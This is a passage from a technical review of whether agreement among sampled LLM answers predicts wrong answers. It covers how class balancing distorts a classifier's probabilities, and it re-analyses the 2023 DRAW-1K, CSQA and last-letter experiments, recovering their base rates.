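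Overlap between the bins adds to the problem. In the example, R-squared is 0.96 for the separate levels and 0.99 for the cumulative ones. Neighbouring cumulative bins share most of their questions, so random error in one bin's failure rate carries over to the next and the points form a smooth curve. If a bin of 500 questions lies inside a bin of 600, and the questions are independent with the same chance of failure, the random errors in the two failure rates have a correlation of $\sqrt{500/600}$, or 0.91.

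A line can fit a smooth curve well even when the variables are unrelated. *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* describes this problem in random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. Fitting a line to such a series over time gives an R-squared of around 0.44, although the series has no trend. The R-squared on DRAW-1K was much higher, at 0.97, so overlap alone is unlikely to explain the 2023 results. Failures probably did become more common as entropy rose, but the R-squared values don't show how well the entropy of a single question predicts whether its answer is wrong.

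### Fifty samples per question

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, July 2026), a much larger study, measured the relationship question by question. It analysed 265,000 responses that 53 students in a graduate computer science course had collected for an assignment. Each student drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1.0. The models were GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano.

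The questions came from two difficult benchmarks. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME is a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Ding calculated the Spearman rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values, between agreement and whether the majority answer was correct. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. All twelve remained positive after a correction for multiple tests.

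Ding calls these correlations weak. They are easier to judge as AUROCs. If a share $b$ of the majority answers are wrong and no two questions have the same agreement, a rank correlation of $\rho$ corresponds to

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{12\,b\,(1-b)}}$$

Ties reduce the result, so the formula gives an upper limit. For Ding's correlations, this limit ranges from 0.62 to 0.72 on GPQA and from 0.74 to 0.87 on AIME. "Weak" is therefore a fair description of the GPQA correlations but understates most of the AIME ones. One likely reason for the difference is that GPQA questions have only four options, so a model that is guessing will often repeat an answer, whereas 50 poor attempts at an AIME problem can produce many different numbers.

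GPT-4.1, the largest model, had the lowest correlation on both benchmarks. Its agreement was 0.8 or higher on 77% of its GPQA entries (an entry is one student's 50 samples for one question), and its majority answer was wrong on 48% of those entries. Its overall failure rate on GPQA was 52%, so high agreement made a wrong answer only slightly less likely. GPT-4.1 mini was right about as often (on 52% of entries, against 48% for GPT-4.1), but its average agreement was lower, at 0.82 against 0.89.

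### How far to trust the audit

The data have obvious weaknesses. The students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, so their results are not fully independent. Nobody recorded which version of each model answered or when. Ding also suspects that a few GPQA questions have a wrong or ambiguous answer key, which would make some correct majority answers look like confident errors.

To check whether unrecorded model versions could explain the results, Ding ran GPT-4.1 and mini again on 48 GPQA questions, with recorded versions, one fixed prompt and 20 samples per question. Both models got 48% of the questions right. GPT-4.1 again had the higher agreement, reaching 0.8 on 81% of questions compared with 63% for mini. But the gap in correlation mostly disappeared. The correlation was 0.35 for GPT-4.1 and 0.41 for mini, a difference well within the margin of error. The re-run supports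 the finding that GPT-4.1 repeats itself more without being right more often, but it doesn't settle whether agreement predicts GPT-4.1's errors less well than mini's.

Ding also tested whether the models were agreeing on an answer or only on a letter. The two models answered 48 GPQA questions, 12 with each correct letter, in the original order and after two random shuffles of the options. Mini's majority vote chose the same content in all three orders for only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's did for 56%. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, regardless of which answer was there, compared with 25% for an even spread. Some of the agreement on GPQA therefore depends on where the options are placed.

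Mini's accuracy also fell after shuffling, from 50% to 29%. A bias against answering D can't easily explain this, because the correct answers were already spread evenly over the four letters in the original order. The drop could be partly chance, since there were 48 questions and the confidence intervals overlap.

### Other models and tasks

Agreement predicts correctness better on some other models. Ding drew ten samples per question from each of three Claude models on 48 GPQA questions, and the correlation was 0.29 for Haiku 4.5, 0.74 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.44 for Opus 4.7. The confidence intervals are wide, and Ding could not control the temperature. Opus, the largest of the three, again had the highest agreement but not the highest accuracy.

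*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) studied agents, models that search for and read documents before they answer. Four models each attempted 200 questions ten times. The questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. Mehta counted how many different sequences of actions each model took on a question. The models were right 82–87% of the time when they took at most two different sequences, and 41–65% of the time when they took four or more. AUROCs for predicting a wrong majority answer ranged from 0.62 to 0.78.

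Flagging worked much better for Gemini 3 Pro than for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Gemini 3 Pro, flagging questions with more than four action sequences had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.54, against a base rate of about 0.28. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best rule used entropy and had a precision of only 0.24, against a base rate of about 0.19. Mehta reports the best feature for each model, so the results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new questions.

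Part of the relationship comes from difficulty, since hard questions produce both more scatter and more errors. When Mehta controlled for difficulty, the correlation between the number of sequences and correctness was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, and close to zero for Claude. This may overcorrect, because Mehta estimated difficulty from the same four models' scores, which include the outcomes to be predicted. A flag can still work if difficulty causes both scatter and failure, as long as the two occur together. But a flag that mainly detects hard questions will be less useful on a benchmark where nearly all the questions are hard.

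GPQA may be such a benchmark for small models. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew at least 64 samples per question from two of them on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions. These are the shares of majority answers that were correct, with the number of questions in parentheses:

| Agreement | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to below 0.50 | 33.9% (56) | 30.4% (79) |
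| 0.50 to below 0.75 | 27.7% (83) | 33.3% (84) |
| 0.75 to 1 | 52.5% (59) | 28.6% (35) |

Qwen's accuracy is noticeably higher only at the highest level of agreement, and even there nearly half the answers are wrong. Llama's accuracy shows no useful trend as agreement rises. It is lowest in the highest-agreement group, but that group has only 35 answers, ten of them correct, so the small decline could easily be chance. Llama's single responses were right 27% of the time, barely better than guessing among four options.

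When a model is very accurate, the spread of its answers can fail to reveal its few errors. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score (2026)*, GPT-5 gave the same answer all five times on 75 of 77 questions from the US law school admission test. Its two errors were among those 75, so flagging the two questions on which its answers differed would have caught neither.

### From a correlation to a flag

A correlation summarizes the whole range of agreement, whereas a flag divides the questions at one threshold. Ding's GPQA figures are detailed enough to calculate what would happen if a system flagged every entry with agreement below 0.8:

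| Model | Rank correlation | Base rate | Share flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.29 |

Nano and GPT-4.1 have almost the same correlation, but the flag catches 58% of nano's failures and only 29% of GPT-4.1's. In all four rows, precision is 10 to 20 percentage points higher than the base rate, so the flags beat random flagging, but about a third of them are false alarms. A positive correlation is a good reason to try agreement as a feature, but it doesn't show where to set the threshold or whether the resulting precision and recall would be good enough for a particular purpose.

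A correlation between spread and failure also doesn't show that a system can fix the answers it flags. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) tested a program that asked a small model each question again in three different wordings and replaced the original answer if fewer than half of the new answers matched it. The matching score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.99. But no task's result changed, even though the program made more than four times as many calls to the model as answering once.

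## What training on balanced data changes

Wrong answers are usually the minority, so a classifier trained on the natural mix of right and wrong answers may learn never to flag a wrong one. If a model fails on 185 of 1,000 training questions, a classifier that flags nothing is 81.5% accurate. That failure rate is about what the published scores of Ngu and colleagues imply for DRAW-1K.

Such a classifier may even estimate the probability of failure correctly. By default, most classifiers flag a question only when this estimate exceeds 0.5, and if the features are weak, there may be no group of questions with a risk that high. In the invented example of five entropy levels above, the model fails on 39% of the questions at the highest level, so a classifier that estimated the risk at every level exactly would flag none of the 1,000 questions.

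One remedy is to lower the threshold for flagging a failure. Ngu and colleagues instead used balanced training, which makes failures and successes count equally while the classifier learns. In theory, both can produce exactly the same flags, but balanced training also inflates the predicted probabilities of failure.

### Three ways to balance

A classifier learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that grows as its predictions get worse. If $q_i$ is the classifier's output for question $i$, the usual loss is

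$$L = -\sum_{\text{failures}} \ln q_i \;-\; \sum_{\text{successes}} \ln(1-q_i)$$

With the natural mix, the first sum has 185 terms and the second has 815, so the successes pull most outputs down.

Random oversampling copies randomly chosen failures until there are 815 of them. Each failure then appears 4.4 times on average, and its term in the loss counts that many times. Class weights do the same without copies, by multiplying every failure's term by $w = 815/185 = 4.4$:

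$$L_w = -w\sum_{\text{failures}} \ln q_i \;-\; \sum_{\text{successes}} \ln(1-q_i)$$

Random undersampling deletes successes until 185 remain. On average, the resulting loss equals the weighted loss divided by 4.4, but it is noisier because undersampling discards 630 of the 1,000 questions.

SMOTE, a popular variant of oversampling, creates synthetic failures. It picks a real failure and one of its nearest neighbours among the other failures, then places a new point at random on the line between them. This works poorly for diversity features. If 20 responses each give one answer, the lowest possible entropy is 0, when all agree, and the next lowest is 0.20, when one differs. SMOTE can still create a failure with an entropy of 0.1, which no real set of 20 responses could have.

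Researchers should balance only the training data. Precision rises with the base rate, so a balanced test set would overstate the flags' precision.

### From balanced outputs to real probabilities

Take a group of questions that share the same features and have a real failure risk of $p$. If the classifier gives them all the output $q$, their average weighted loss is

$$-wp\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

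Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives the output that minimizes this loss:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = w\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Balanced training therefore multiplies the odds of failure by $w$. At a base rate of $b$, the weight is $w = (1-b)/b$, and solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{qb}{qb + (1-q)(1-b)}$$

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves a more general version, which converts a probability that is correct at one base rate into the correct probability at another. The theorem assumes that only the base rate changes, so failures must have the same distribution of features in training as in use, and so must successes. Random copying, random deletion and weighting preserve those distributions on average, but SMOTE does not.

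At a base rate of 0.185, the correction gives these values:

| Output after balanced training | Real failure risk |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.185 |
| 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 0.815 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.67 |

An output of 0.5 always corresponds to the base rate $b$, so the default threshold flags every question that is riskier than average. To flag only the questions that the model is more likely to answer wrongly than correctly, the user has to raise the threshold to $1-b$, here 0.815.

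The best threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Elkan shows that if correct decisions cost nothing, the total cost is lowest when the system flags every question whose real risk exceeds

$$\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm} + \text{cost of a missed failure}}$$

If missing a failure is nine times as bad as checking a question needlessly, a question should be checked when its risk of failure is above 0.1. At a base rate of 0.185, a classifier trained on balanced data outputs 0.33 for a question with a real risk of 0.1, so the threshold should be 0.33. Leaving it at 0.1 would flag questions with a real risk as low as 2.5%.

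### Why the ranking should stay the same

Taking logarithms of the odds shows what balancing does to the order of the questions:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} + \ln\frac{b}{1-b}$$

The last term is the same for every question, and at a base rate of 0.185 it is −1.48. Balancing therefore shifts every question's log-odds by the same constant and doesn't change how the questions rank by risk. The precision-recall curve, AUPRC and AUROC depend only on that ranking, so for an ideal classifier all three would be the same with or without balancing.

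The five entropy levels, where the base rate was 0.30, make this concrete:

| Entropy level | Real failure risk | Output after balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.60 |

With the default threshold, the balanced classifier flags the 400 questions at levels 4 and 5. These include 150 of the 300 failures, so its precision is 0.375 and its recall is 0.50. A classifier trained on the natural mix flags the same 400 questions if the user lowers its threshold to 0.30. The only difference is that its probabilities are right, while the balanced classifier assigns a 60% risk of failure to questions that the model answers wrongly 39% of the time.

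### Real classifiers mostly behave this way

The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers often balance their data because most patients don't have the disease. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) used data on 3,369 women with ovarian or nearby tumours, of which 20% were malignant. They fitted logistic regressions, a simple kind of classifier, to the data in its natural mix and to data balanced by oversampling, undersampling or SMOTE.

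At a threshold of 0.5, the standard model trained on the natural mix caught 31% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 4% of the benign tumours. Balancing the training data raised recall to around 70%, but so did lowering the unbalanced model's threshold to 0.192, the share of cancers in its training data. Either change raised the share of benign tumours wrongly flagged to 22–26% and, at the test set's proportion of cancers, lowered precision from about 0.67 to between 0.41 and 0.47. AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with either training set.

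The probabilities changed about as much as the formula predicts. The calibration intercept is the constant that must be added to a model's log-odds to make its probabilities right on average. Cancers made up 19.2% of the training data before balancing, so the formula gives an intercept of −1.44 after balancing. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured intercepts from −1.32 to −1.50 with balancing and about 0.05 without it.

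They also estimated the practical harm using net benefit, which adds credit for each cancer caught and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm. The penalty depends on the risk threshold at which a doctor would act. For doctors whose threshold was a stated risk of 30% or higher, relying on a balanced model was worse than referring nobody.

Logistic regression is simpler than the neural networks that Ngu and colleagues trained. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested eight types of model on ten clinical data sets, and one of the models was a neural network that predicted diabetes from a survey of 253,680 people. These are its results:

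| Training data | AUROC | AUPRC | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mix, 13.9% with diabetes | 0.83 | 0.42 | −0.09 |
| Random oversampling | 0.82 | 0.41 | −1.71 |
| Random undersampling | 0.82 | 0.41 | −1.83 |
| SMOTE | 0.80 | 0.37 | −1.47 |

The formula predicts an intercept of −1.82. None of the three methods raised AUPRC, to two decimal places, in any of the 15 combinations of model and data set. Undersampling raised the AUROC of one random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, from 0.88 to 0.91. But its AUPRC fell from 0.22 to 0.19, so it was not better overall at flagging wrong answers.

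Balancing looks much more useful when researchers score a classifier at a fixed threshold than when they score it across all thresholds. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) compared SMOTE with no balancing for many pairs of classifier and data set. SMOTE scored higher in 83.5% of pairs on G-mean, which combines recall with the share of negatives left unflagged, but in 49.7% on AUROC and only 34.3% on AUPRC. With random forests and gradient boosting, two strong types of classifier, tuning the threshold without balancing gave a higher G-mean than SMOTE did.

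### Cases where balancing helps

The argument that balancing preserves the ranking depends on the classifier being able to learn the real risk at every combination of features, which some classifiers can't do. A decision tree, for example, splits the training questions into smaller and smaller groups, and a pruning step then removes splits that don't seem to help. Elkan points out that when one class is rare, pruning can remove every split, so the tree gives all questions the same score and cannot rank them. Balancing can prevent this.

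Intharah and colleagues describe a 2019 comparison by Kovács on 104 data sets, in which balancing with SMOTE raised the average AUROC of decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881. It also helped the three other types of classifier tested, including the multilayer perceptron, the kind of neural network that Ngu and colleagues relied on most. A later study by Elor and Averbuch-Elor found that balancing helped weak classifiers but did not improve the predictions of strong ones. Balancing could therefore have improved the ranking in the 2023 experiments, but checking this would require a comparison with the same networks trained on the natural mix.

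In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) partly defends resampling even for strong classifiers. On five data sets, SMOTE raised the average AUROC of random forests and gradient boosting from 0.850 to 0.867 and AUPRC from 0.606 to 0.612. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, rose only from 0.052 to 0.061. Liu considers the gains worth the slightly worse calibration. Class weights raised AUROC to 0.861 with a calibration error of 0.058.

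Undersampling did worst, with an AUROC of 0.839 and a calibration error of 0.186. It did the most damage on a data set with only 34 positive cases among 2,417, where it raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu mainly blames the tiny training set, because a model trained on another balanced sample of the same size did just as badly. But that sample was balanced too, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of size and balancing. At a base rate of 1.4%, a classifier trained on balanced data that had learned nothing would output 0.5 for everyone and have a calibration error of 0.486, so the shift in base rate could explain most of the damage.

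### Repairing the probabilities

The correction formula works only if balancing has shifted the outputs by the predicted amount. When Liu applied it to gradient boosting after SMOTE, the calibration error rose from 0.090 to 0.096. On one data set it more than doubled, from 0.035 to 0.082. Liu attributes this to SMOTE's invented cases, which change the distribution of features. Another likely reason is that gradient boosting was already badly calibrated on the natural mix, with an error of 0.082, and a correction for the base rate can't fix that.

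A safer method is to set aside some labelled questions in their natural mix and use them to learn how the classifier's outputs relate to observed failure rates. Isotonic regression fits a curve that can take any shape as long as it never falls, and it cut Liu's calibration error from 0.090 to 0.026. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, which needs less data but can have the wrong shape. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, conclude that Platt scaling may be appropriate after undersampling if it would have calibrated the same model trained on all the data. Both methods use labelled questions that could otherwise have trained the classifier.

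How much this matters depends on how the outputs are used. Thoria and colleagues use balanced class weights in their failure detector but score it by AUPRC, which ignores calibration. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) does need calibrated probabilities, because it estimates a language model's accuracy on a set of questions by averaging a classifier's predictions for the individual answers. If the classifier had balanced training and uninformative features, it would output 0.5 for every answer, and the estimated accuracy would be 50% even if the model answered 81.5% of the questions correctly. The paper's main configuration therefore combines class balancing with isotonic regression. When it was trained on one easy and one hard benchmark, its average error on unseen benchmarks ranged from 3 to 15 percentage points across nine language models.

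The simplest approach to classifying wrong answers, and the one Elkan recommends, is to train on the natural mix of right and wrong answers and set the threshold by how bad each kind of error is. Balancing the data is worthwhile if it improves AUPRC on held-out questions.

### Copies on both sides of the split

Researchers must separate the test questions from the training questions before they oversample. Otherwise, copies of the same failure can end up in both sets. Suppose a failure appears four times after oversampling and a random fifth of the data goes into the test set. For any copy in the test set, the probability that at least one of the other three is in the training set is $1 - 0.2^3$, or 0.992.

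A flexible classifier can memorize these duplicated failures. Centroid distance makes this easy, because a number with many decimal places can identify a question almost uniquely. Since only failures have copies, the classifier can learn to flag any question it has seen before, and both precision and recall will be far higher than on new questions. Applying SMOTE before the split causes a similar leak, because a point generated from a test failure can end up in the training set. Undersampling before the split creates no copies, but it leaves the test set artificially balanced.

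Balancing the whole data set before splitting it is a common mistake. Intharah and colleagues examined a random sample of 300 applications of SMOTE and estimated that 37% of applications make it. They also cite a 2021 review by Vandewiele and colleagues, which found more than 20 studies that predicted premature birth with near-perfect scores. The scores fell sharply when the reviewers split the data before oversampling.

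Ngu and colleagues kept the natural mix in their test sets, which suggests that they split the data before balancing it.

### A probable slip in the 2023 paper

In their August 2023 preprint, Ngu and colleagues describe their training data as balanced, but in the next sentence they write that "the majority class was randomly oversampled." Copying more of the larger class would make the imbalance worse. With 185 failures and 815 successes, doubling the successes would cut the share of failures from 18.5% to about 10%.

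Changing one word would correct the sentence, to mean either that the minority class was oversampled or that the majority class was undersampled. Ngu's *Diversity Measures for Error Prediction in Large Language Models*, a project poster from September 2023, supports the second reading, because its caption for the classifier results describes the training data set as "undersampled".

The results also suggest that the classifiers were trained on balanced data. On DRAW-1K, the ten-layer network's flags had a precision of 0.41. If its probabilities had been right for the natural mix and it had flagged only questions it scored above 0.5, more than half of its flags would have been correct. Inflated outputs would produce precision below 0.5, whereas copying the successes would have lowered the outputs and made flags rarer.

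Both corrected readings give the same formula for real probabilities, but they imply very different amounts of training data. Oversampling would have kept every training question, while undersampling would have left at most about 370 of DRAW-1K's 1,000 questions before Ngu and colleagues set any aside for testing, and 370 questions is very little data for a ten-layer network.

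## Classifiers trained on three benchmarks in 2023

In February 2023, Shakarian, Koyyalamudi and colleagues (2023) tried to predict ChatGPT's mistakes from the question alone. In *An Independent Evaluation of ChatGPT on Mathematical Word Problems (MWP)*, they trained classifiers on the number of equations, unknowns and arithmetic operations in each problem. These counts come from the correct equations, which a user would not have. In August, Ngu and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, tested diversity features that do not require the correct equations.

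### Counting operations in the true equations

Both papers use DRAW-1K, a set of 1,000 algebra word problems that Upadhyay and Chang (2016) collected from algebra.com for *Annotating Derivations*. In a typical problem, the solver must find how many litres of a 32% sodium solution and how many of a 12% solution make 50 litres of a 20% solution. The answer is 20 litres of the first and 30 of the second. Each problem comes with its answer and the equations that solve it.

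Shakarian and colleagues use this problem as their example: one whole number is three times a second, and adding 20 to the smaller gives 6 more than the larger. If the smaller number is $m$ and the larger is $n$, the equations are

$$m - n = 6 - 20 \qquad\qquad 3m - n = 0$$

That makes two equations, two unknowns, one multiplication and three subtractions. ChatGPT set up the problem correctly but made an algebra mistake and answered 42 and 14 instead of 21 and 7.

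They ran all 1,000 problems through ChatGPT three times. In January and again in February, they told it to return only the final numbers, and it failed on 84% both times. In a second February run they let it show its work, and the reported failure rate dropped to 20%. In all three runs, failures became more common as the number of additions and subtractions rose, with R-squared values from 0.82 to 0.92. Like the R-squared values for entropy, these describe groups of problems, not individual problems.

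To predict individual failures, they trained a random forest and XGBoost, a gradient boosting program that adds decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. They used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the problems into five parts and tests on each part once after training on the other four. The last two columns below compare each precision with the share of problems that ChatGPT did not get fully right.

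| Run | Classifier | Precision | Recall | Not fully right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, answer only | Random forest | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.865 | 1.04 |
| January, answer only | XGBoost | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.865 | 1.10 |
| February, answer only | Random forest | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.866 | 1.09 |
| February, answer only | XGBoost | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.866 | 1.13 |
| February, showing work | Random forest | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.487 | 1.60 |
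| February, showing work | XGBoost | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.487 | 1.58 |

The precision of 0.98 looks impressive, but flagging at random would have reached 0.87. The flags were more informative when ChatGPT showed its work.

Shakarian and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers rely on an "oracle", the ground-truth equations. They argue that a program could extract the equations from the problem, and that it wouldn't need to get them exactly right because the features are only counts. That may be so, but anyone who has the correct equations can solve them with ordinary software and doesn't need ChatGPT.

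### A base rate of 49%, not 20%

The table above uses 0.487 for the run with work shown, although the paper reports a failure rate of 20%. The paper's own precision and recall figures show that 20% cannot be the base rate for the classifiers. Let $b$ be the base rate, $r$ the recall on failures and $s$ the share of successes that the classifier leaves unflagged, which the paper lists as the recall on correct answers. Then precision $P$ is

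$$P = \frac{rb}{rb + (1-s)(1-b)}$$

and solving for the odds of failure gives

$$\frac{b}{1-b} = \frac{P\,(1-s)}{(1-P)\,r}$$

For the random forest, $P$ is 0.78, $r$ is 0.69 and $s$ is 0.82, so the odds are

$$\frac{0.78 \times 0.18}{0.22 \times 0.69} = 0.925$$

and the base rate is 0.48. XGBoost's figures give 0.49. With a base rate of 0.20, the random forest's recall and false alarms would have produced a precision of 0.49 instead of 0.78.

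Partial credit probably explains the discrepancy. Of the 1,000 responses, 513 were fully right, 287 contained some of the right numbers but not all, 186 had no right number, and 14 gave "no solution" as the answer. The 20% failure rate counts only the last two groups. Counting the 287 partly right responses as failures too raises the rate to 0.487, which is very close to the recovered values. Leaving them out would give 200 failures in 713, or 0.28.

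Shakarian and colleagues seem to have trained the classifiers on labels that count partly right answers as wrong, even though they say they use the looser definition throughout. A balanced test set would also have a base rate near 0.49, but the same formula gives 0.86 to 0.88 for the answer-only runs, so they didn't balance those, and they describe no special treatment of the third run.

The stricter definition is the benchmark's own. Upadhyay and Chang count a problem as solved only if every number in the reference solution appears in the answer. The choice of definition also affects how good the classifier looks, because the random forest's precision of 0.78 is 3.9 times a base rate of 0.20 but only 1.6 times a base rate of 0.487.

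### From equations to twenty responses

In the August experiment, Ngu and colleagues replaced the equation counts with entropy, Gini impurity and centroid distance. These diversity features don't depend on the subject of the question, so the researchers could use them for three kinds of task. Equation counts need no responses from the model, but according to Ngu's poster, the diversity features came from 20 responses per question.

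Ngu and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each benchmark on GPT-3.5's responses at temperature 0.7. They balanced the training data but left the test data in its natural mix. They did not test whether a classifier trained on one benchmark works on another.

Ngu and colleagues' main classifier was a multilayer perceptron, a neural network in which each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. It had ten layers, which is a lot for three input numbers. They compared it with networks of five and 15 layers, with XGBoost, and with AdaBoost, an older method that trains a series of simple classifiers, each giving more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. They later published the work at the 2024 IEEE International Conference on Semantic Computing.

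### Which benchmark is "CSQA"?

Two question sets are called CSQA, and Ngu and colleagues appear to cite the wrong one. They describe a set of 9,741 multiple-choice questions but cite *Complex Sequential Question Answering* (Saha, Pahuja and colleagues, 2018), which presents about 200,000 dialogues with 1.6 million turns. The questions in those dialogues draw on a large database of facts and aren't multiple-choice. One asks which rivers flow through India but not China. The answers include lists of places, counts and requests for clarification.

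CommonsenseQA matches on both points. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, paid crowd workers to write questions with five answer options each. One question asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day, and the options are waterfall, bridge, valley, pebble and mountain. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "commonsense_qa"* lists 9,741 training questions. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models*, list the same number under the name CSQA and credit Talmor and colleagues. Ngu and colleagues cite the Diao paper as their source for the last-letter task, so they had probably seen the abbreviation there.

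This difference affects how to read the results, because a guess among five options is right a fifth of the time. Some of the questions are also debatable. Talmor and colleagues had two people check each question and kept it if at least one chose the intended answer. They measured human accuracy at 88.9%. When GPT-3.5 gives the same defensible answer 20 times but the answer key lists a different one, diversity features cannot predict that the answer will be marked wrong.

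### The results

These are the results for all the classifiers in the paper's tables. Precision and recall are for predicting failures, and the next column gives the share of successes that each classifier left unflagged.

| Benchmark | Classifier | Precision | Recall | Successes left unflagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 10 layers | 0.592 | 0.461 | 0.798 | 0.667 |
| CSQA | 15 layers | 0.593 | 0.461 | 0.799 | 0.667 |
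| CSQA | XGBoost | 0.525 | 0.474 | 0.727 | 0.628 |
| CSQA | AdaBoost | 0.589 | 0.458 | 0.796 | 0.665 |
| DRAW-1K | 5 layers | 0.398 | 0.701 | 0.759 | 0.748 |
| DRAW-1K | 10 layers | 0.414 | 0.690 | 0.778 | 0.762 |
| DRAW-1K | 15 layers | 0.412 | 0.696 | 0.771 | 0.757 |
| DRAW-1K | XGBoost | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.857 | 0.769 |
| DRAW-1K | AdaBoost | 0.380 | 0.636 | 0.765 | 0.741 |
| Last letters | 5 layers | 0.596 | 0.706 | 0.620 | 0.657 |
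| Last letters | 10 layers | 0.613 | 0.738 | 0.613 | 0.657 |
| Last letters | 15 layers | 0.637 | 0.656 | 0.698 | 0.680 |
| Last letters | XGBoost | 0.619 | 0.644 | 0.688 | 0.669 |
| Last letters | AdaBoost | 0.614 | 0.734 | 0.635 | 0.678 |

Network depth makes little difference to the results. On CSQA the 10-layer and 15-layer networks perform almost identically, and on DRAW-1K the three networks differ by at most 0.016 in precision and 0.011 in recall. On the last-letter task the 15-layer network has higher precision and lower recall than the 10-layer one, which could mean only that the two have similar precision-recall curves but different thresholds. AdaBoost comes close to the networks on CSQA and the last-letter task. This suggests that the three features limit the results more than the choice of classifier does.

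On DRAW-1K, XGBoost has the highest accuracy of the five classifiers but by far the lowest recall. It catches 38% of failures, while the ten-layer network catches 69%. Its accuracy is high because it flags fewer questions and most answers on this benchmark are right.

The paper doesn't give the sizes of its test sets, so the uncertainty in its results is hard to judge. DRAW-1K has a standard test set of 200 problems. If Ngu and colleagues used that set, or one of the same size, about 37 of the problems would be failures and the ten-layer network would flag about 62. Its precision of 0.414 would then have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.29 to 0.54. This interval is well above the precision of random flagging, as the next calculation shows, but too wide to rank most of the classifiers.

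### Recovering the base rates

The paper's tables don't list the base rates, but the formula used above for the equation-based classifiers can recover them. For the ten-layer network, the odds of failure on each benchmark are

$$\text{CSQA:}\quad \frac{0.592 \times 0.202}{0.408 \times 0.461} = 0.636$$

$$\text{DRAW-1K:}\quad \frac{0.414 \times 0.222}{0.586 \times 0.690} = 0.227$$

$$\text{Last letters:}\quad \frac{0.613 \times 0.387}{0.387 \times 0.738} = 0.831$$

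Dividing each value by one plus itself gives base rates of 0.389, 0.185 and 0.454. The other classifiers were presumably tested on the same questions, so their values should give the same base rates. They give 0.388 to 0.390 on CSQA and 0.185 to 0.187 on DRAW-1K. On the last-letter task they give 0.440 to 0.447, slightly below the ten-layer network's 0.454.

The table below uses these rates to show how the ten-layer network would perform on 1,000 questions from each benchmark, compared with flagging the same number of questions at random.

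| Benchmark | Failures | Flags | Failures caught | Caught at random | Precision | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 389 | 303 | 179 | 118 | 0.592 | 1.5 times |
| DRAW-1K | 185 | 309 | 128 | 57 | 0.414 | 2.2 times |
| Last letters | 454 | 546 | 335 | 248 | 0.613 | 1.35 times |

DRAW-1K has the lowest precision of the three benchmarks but the largest gain over chance. Nearly six in ten flags are false alarms, yet the network still finds more than twice as many failures as the same number of random flags would. On the last-letter task, the network flags over half of the questions, and no classifier could do better than 2.2 times chance because the base rate of failure is 0.454.

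The average of the recall on failures and the share of successes left unflagged doesn't depend on the base rate, so it can be used to compare the benchmarks. It equals the AUROC of a two-valued score (flagged or unflagged), if ties count as half. The average is 0.63 for CSQA, 0.73 for DRAW-1K and 0.68 for the last-letter task. CSQA, the multiple-choice benchmark, ranks lowest, as GPQA did against AIME in Ding's correlation study. The reason may be the same, although debatable answer keys could also contribute on CSQA.

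The same average is 0.755 for the random forest trained on equation counts, with ChatGPT showing its work. The diversity features, at 0.73, therefore come close to features taken from the true equations. The comparison is rough because the model, the prompts and possibly the definition of failure were different.

### How did partly right answers count?

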